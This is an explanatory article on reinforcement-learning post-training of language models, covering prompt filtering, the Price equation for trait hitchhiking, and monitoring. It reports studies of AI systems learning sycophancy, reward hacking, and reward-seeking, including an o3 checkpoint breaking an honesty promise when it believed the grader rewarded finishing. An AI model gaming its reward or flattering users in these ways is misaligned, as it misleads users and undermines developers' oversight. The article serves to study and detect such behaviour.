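Dropping tied groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, leaves the reward objective intact, but stronger selection changes it. When GRPO uses large groups and samples prompts uniformly, a small gain at a pass rate of 1% counts five times as much as the same gain at 50%. If prompts are instead sampled in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, the gain at 1% counts only a fifth as much as the gain at 50%. Dropping tied groups also removes their share of any KL penalty, so the policy can drift further on those prompts.

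A filter can also shut out the hardest prompts for good if it relies on old pass rates. The immediate cost may be small. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compares training on different parts of MATH, with average accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 36.1% |
| All | 37.6% | 46.7% |
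| Solved at least once in eight attempts | 38.1% | 47.6% |
| Never solved in eight attempts | 31.9% | 35.5% |

The effect of training the smaller model on a single unsolved problem varied widely. One problem raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.0% to 71.4%, and another lowered it to 48.0%. In one harmful case, the model had guessed a correct answer without any reasoning, and the reward reinforced the guess. The model's average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46. Hard prompts are therefore worth retesting as the policy improves, but a developer should read the model's first correct answers to them before adding those prompts to training.

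Noise in the reward creates the opposite problem, because a variance filter can select prompts just because their rewards are noisy. Suppose one prompt has a real reward variance of 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.04, while another has a real variance of 0.03 and a noise variance of 0.005. The filter ranks the first prompt higher (0.05 against 0.035), although the second has the better signal. In FrozenLake, filtering still helped when up to about half of the environment's transitions were random, but not at 80% or above.

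If the noise changes each time a judge scores an answer, scoring every answer twice lets the filter rank prompts by the covariance between the two sets of scores, which estimates the real variance because independent errors cancel. Repeated scoring does not remove consistent errors. A checker that always accepts one particular wrong answer can make an unsolvable prompt look like a hard one with occasional successes, and dynamic sampling will keep exactly the groups in which that answer appears.

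## Checking which behaviours the reward reinforces

The spread of rewards, the normalisation and the choice of prompts determine how strongly each group of answers moves the policy. Whether the policy becomes more accurate, wordier or more flattering depends on what the high-scoring answers have in common.

### The Price equation

Let s(y) measure how much of some trait an answer y has. It could be the answer's length in tokens, or 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not. The trait level T is the average of s over the policy's answers. A training step multiplies each answer's probability by a ratio ω = π_new(y)/π_old(y), so the new trait level is the old policy's average of ω·s. Because ω averages 1, the change is:

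ΔT = E[ω·s] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for language models. The equation holds exactly for any update if the score of a given answer stays the same.

To bring in the reward, suppose that a step raises each answer's log-probability by η times its advantage A. For small η, the ratio ω is then about 1 + η·A, and for each prompt:

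ΔT ≈ η · Cov(A, s)

A trait that adds nothing to the reward can spread if it tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons. If every answer to a prompt is the same length, training on that prompt favours neither longer nor shorter answers.

If s is the reward itself and the baseline is the mean reward, the expected reward grows by about η times the reward variance.

Real gradient steps change the probabilities of common answers faster than those of rare ones, and because all answers share the same weights, reinforcing flattery on one prompt can make it more likely on others. A trait's covariance with the advantage therefore predicts whether the trait will become more or less common better than it predicts how quickly.

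### Four answers and two traits

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a question equally often, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. With η = 0.4, the update changes their probabilities as follows:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Flatters the user | Tokens | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.25 | yes | 300 | 25% | 27.5% |
| B | 1 | +0.25 | yes | 240 | 25% | 27.5% |
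| C | 1 | +0.25 | no | 200 | 25% | 27.5% |
| D | 0 | −0.75 | no | 140 | 25% | 17.5% |

The covariance between advantage and flattery is 0.125, so the share of flattering answers rises by 0.4 × 0.125, from 50% to 55%. For length, the covariance is 20 tokens, so the average answer grows from 220 tokens to 228. Accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%. The reward didn't score flattery or length, but both increased because the only wrong answer was short and contained no flattery.

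In a single group this may be chance. Flattery keeps growing only if it accompanies correct answers on many prompts.

GRPO divides by the reward's standard deviation, which turns the covariance between reward and trait into their correlation multiplied by the trait's standard deviation. In the example this product is 0.29, however small the gap between the two rewards. A trait that accompanies a trivial difference in score can therefore spread as fast as one that accompanies a large difference.

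### How well the equation tracks training

Soubki and colleagues first simulated a tabular policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Each answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some answers also had a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The Price equation was guaranteed to reproduce these curves because the researchers computed the covariance from the exact probabilities before and after each update. The simulation is more useful for judging sample sizes. With at least 64 sampled answers per update, the summed estimate ended within 0.005 of the true change, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 0.024.

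The second test concerned sycophancy. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt included a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the condition. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 512 questions, each once with one wrong suggestion and once with another, and checked how far its answers followed the change.

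After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions hardly affected models trained with no suggestions or with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time. The average estimate from the Price equation ended within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

This is a weaker case of hitchhiking than the flattery example, because copying the suggestion was itself a way to earn reward. Random guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so a model that is poor at arithmetic doubles its average reward by copying a suggestion that is right half the time.

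The third test tracked traits inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern. In Qwen3.5-2B-Base, Soubki and colleagues chose five features that correlated positively with correct answers to GSM8K problems before training, five that correlated negatively and five that did not correlate. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, so that a given answer kept the same feature scores throughout training.

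Over 20 GRPO updates, the positive features generally rose and the negative ones generally fell. For these ten features, the predicted and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98. Most of the movement happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving after that. A correlation measured before the run can therefore predict the direction in which a trait will start to move, but not the total change.

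The equation needs a second term when training changes every layer, because the same answer can then get a different feature score after an update:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission. The two can change a feature in opposite directions. One feature correlated positively with correctness. Over the first three updates, selection raised it by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so it became weaker overall. Someone who tracked only the feature's level would have wrongly concluded that the reward discouraged it.

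The estimates were poorest over those first three updates. The policy changed so much that a few answers received very large ratios ω, and 512 samples carried only as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. Fresh samples confirmed the opposite signs for that feature. But for one of the uncorrelated features, they gave a selection effect of −0.04 in one run, compared with the original estimate of +0.01. Leaving out the first three updates lowered the correlation between predicted and measured changes from 0.999 to 0.90.

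Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting tool rather than a forecast, because computing ω requires the updated model. Cov(A, s) can be computed before the update, but using it depends on the rougher assumption about how a step changes the probabilities.

### Strategies that pay in every environment

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader rewards and produces it.

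A simplified calculation shows how training in varied environments could favour general strategies. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as likely there as a general strategy, and both earn the same advantage when they are used. If all training takes place in that environment and raises both logits by 10, the trick remains 100 times as likely. If the same amount of training covers ten environments, the trick's logit rises by only 1, because the trick earns reward a tenth as often. The general strategy's logit still rises by 10, so the general strategy becomes about 80 times as likely as the trick.

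*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, the less likely reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate. The boundary where it begins to dominate is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of initial probability against training variety. The calculation and the toy model both assume that a single general strategy exists and that practising it in one environment strengthens it in the others.

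Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves just like one that aims to do what the developer intended whenever the two agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how much the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

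They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest:

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

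Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during the run, by amounts that differed between evaluations. The influence of preferences that the documents attributed to other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

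These measurements fit the prediction that general strategies spread, but they do not test it, because nobody varied training diversity. The trend may also not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, using public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect.

Reading a model's reasoning can only partly replace such tests. On evaluations that targeted reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but acted on the grader's presumed preferences in 39% to 42%.

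### When the variance comes from error

The Price equation also explains how a large reward variance can speed up reward hacking. Write the proxy reward as r = q + e, where q is the answer's true quality and e is the reward model's error on it. Under the same approximation as before, one step gives:

Gain in proxy reward ≈ η · (Var(q) + Var(e) + 2·Cov(q, e))

Gain in true quality ≈ η · (Var(q) + Cov(q, e))

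The variance of the errors speeds up only the proxy reward. Some illustrative numbers, with the gains divided by η:

| Situation | Var(q) | Var(e) | Cov(q, e) | Gain in proxy | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Early, with larger errors | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Later, when most answers are good | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
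| Later, when errors favour worse answers | 0.005 | 0.010 | −0.006 | 0.003 | −0.001 |

In the second row, the policy's score rises 60% faster, but its true quality improves no faster. RM-Gemma-2B may be a real example, since it produced the largest proxy gains but never the largest ground-truth gains. The third row shows why problems tend to appear late in training, when errors account for most of the remaining variance. True quality falls only if the errors favour worse answers strongly enough, as in the last row.

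Errors matter here only when the reward model repeats them each time it scores an answer, because random noise averages out of the expected update.

### Overoptimisation and outdated reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this plays out over a run in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model took the place of human judges and labelled preference data, from which the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve:

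R(d) = d · (α − β · log d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence from the initial policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, it peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 and returns to zero at 148. Lowering β to one third moves the peak to a KL divergence of 55 and raises it to 2.5. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so policies could train against them for longer before quality fell. A KL penalty slowed the policy's movement along the curve but did not measurably raise the curve.

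One cause of the fall in these curves is that the reward model learns from answers that the initial policy wrote, and the policy then stops writing answers like them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses this without new labels. Its method retrains the reward model during the run on the old preference pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose answers the current policy is more likely to write. In summarisation and chatbot experiments, this made the reward model more accurate and produced better policies than standard RLHF.

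Like ω in the Price equation, the weights are ratios of probabilities, so a handful of pairs can dominate after a large change in the policy. If the policy develops a new behaviour during training, such as using a phrase that appears in none of the old answers, no weighting of those answers can provide information about it, and the reward model needs new comparisons.

### Advantages whose sign is fragile

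Scoring errors do the most damage when they give a bad answer a positive advantage, because the update then reinforces that answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) estimates which advantages have a reliable sign, based on how much the reward model would have to change to reverse it.

A typical reward model computes its score as w·h + b, where h is a vector that represents the answer and w and b belong to the final layer. With the group mean as baseline, an answer's advantage is A = w·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average vector. Changing w by a vector of length ε changes the advantage by at most ε·‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse the sign is therefore:

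Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε = 0.1 and two answers both have an advantage of 0.5. If the first is at a distance of 1 from the group's average, then Δ = 0.5 and it keeps 80% of its advantage. If the second is at a distance of 5, then Δ = 0.1 and it has no influence. Ono and colleagues do not cut the multiplier off at zero, so an answer's advantage changes sign when Δ is smaller than ε. In practice they set ε from the distribution of Δ in each batch.

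In tests on summarisation and general instructions with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings, as measured by a gold reward model. The baselines included GRPO without division by the standard deviation and methods that use several reward models or the reward model's training data. SignCert-PO also reduced reward hacking.

A large Δ shows that a sign is stable, but the sign may still be wrong. If a reward model has learned a strong preference for longer answers, small changes to its last layer will not reverse that preference, and SignCert-PO will leave the bias almost untouched. Larger margins on the same answers also increase Δ, so a wrong reward model with large margins passes the test more easily than one with small margins.

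### A monitoring procedure

A developer can log most of the relevant quantities from answers that training generates anyway.

1. Before the run, choose five to ten traits that are cheap to score, such as length, flattery, hedging, heavy formatting and special treatment of test cases. Add one that cannot matter, such as whether the token count is even, to see how large a covariance chance can produce.
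2. At every step, record the reward standard deviation within each prompt, the share of tied groups, and the average of advantage times trait. With a group-mean baseline, that average is exactly the covariance within prompts. With other baselines, subtract the group's average trait score first.
3. Average the covariances over many steps. With GRPO advantages and a trait that half of the answers have, 512 answers give a standard error of about 0.02, and 20 such steps reduce it to 0.005.
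4. Every 50 updates or so, sample answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts. Measure the trait levels, the KL divergence from the initial policy, and quality as judged by people or by a model unrelated to the reward.
5. If a trait's covariance stays positive, compute it again among answers that the independent judge considers equally good. If it disappears, the trait was accompanying quality. If it remains, the reward model is probably paying for the trait itself, or for something else that goes with it.

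The combinations below are worth watching for. Each is a reason to read some answers before changing the run.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward spread falls, proxy reward and quality are high | The policy has learned most of what these prompts can teach | Stop, or add harder prompts |
| Reward spread is near zero, quality is low | The policy finds no good answers, or the scores are saturated | Warm up the policy, or repair the reward |
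| Proxy reward and KL rise, quality stalls or falls | Reward hacking | Return to the best checkpoint and collect new comparisons |
| Quality rises, and so does an unwanted trait with positive covariance | Hitchhiking | Change the prompts so that the trait stops paying, or penalise it |
| A trait rises while its covariance is near zero | Spillover through shared weights, or an earlier push | Check other prompts and earlier steps |
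| KL rises while proxy reward and quality stay flat | Noise, or normalisation that magnifies tiny differences | Inspect the groups with the smallest spread, and lower the learning rate |

Changing the prompts is the safer response to hitchhiking where possible. When the suggestions in the sycophancy experiment were right no more often than a guess, the models ended up ignoring them.

Soubki and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ·s, from the reward, but they did not test it. Setting λ to Cov(r, s)/Var(s) removes the covariance exactly. In the example with four answers, λ is 0.5, the rewards become 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, and the share of flattering answers stays at 50%. However, accuracy rises by 5 points instead of 7.5. With λ above 1, a plain wrong answer would outscore a flattering correct one. The penalty also makes the trait scorer part of the reward, so the policy may learn forms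 of flattery that the scorer misses. The developer should therefore measure the trait with a second scorer not used in training.
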